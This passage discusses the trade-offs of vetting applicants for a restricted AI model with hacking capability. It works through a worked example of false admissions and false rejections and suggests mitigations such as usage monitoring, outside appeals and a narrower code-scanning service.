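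Vetting also lets in some criminals and rejects some honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted model and 100 of them are criminals. A check that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants would admit 10 criminals and turn away 495 honest people. Ten criminals with an excellent hacking tool could do a lot of damage, and others could get in with passwords stolen from approved users. The honest people turned away would probably include many independent researchers, students and people in countries where the company can't easily check references.

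The check is still worth having, because without it all 100 criminals would have got in. The company could reduce errors by monitoring what approved users do and by letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. It could also offer people who fail the check a narrower service that, for example, scans only code they can prove is theirs. That would give the owner of the clinic's appointment system most of what they need but be of little use to a criminal who wants to break into it.
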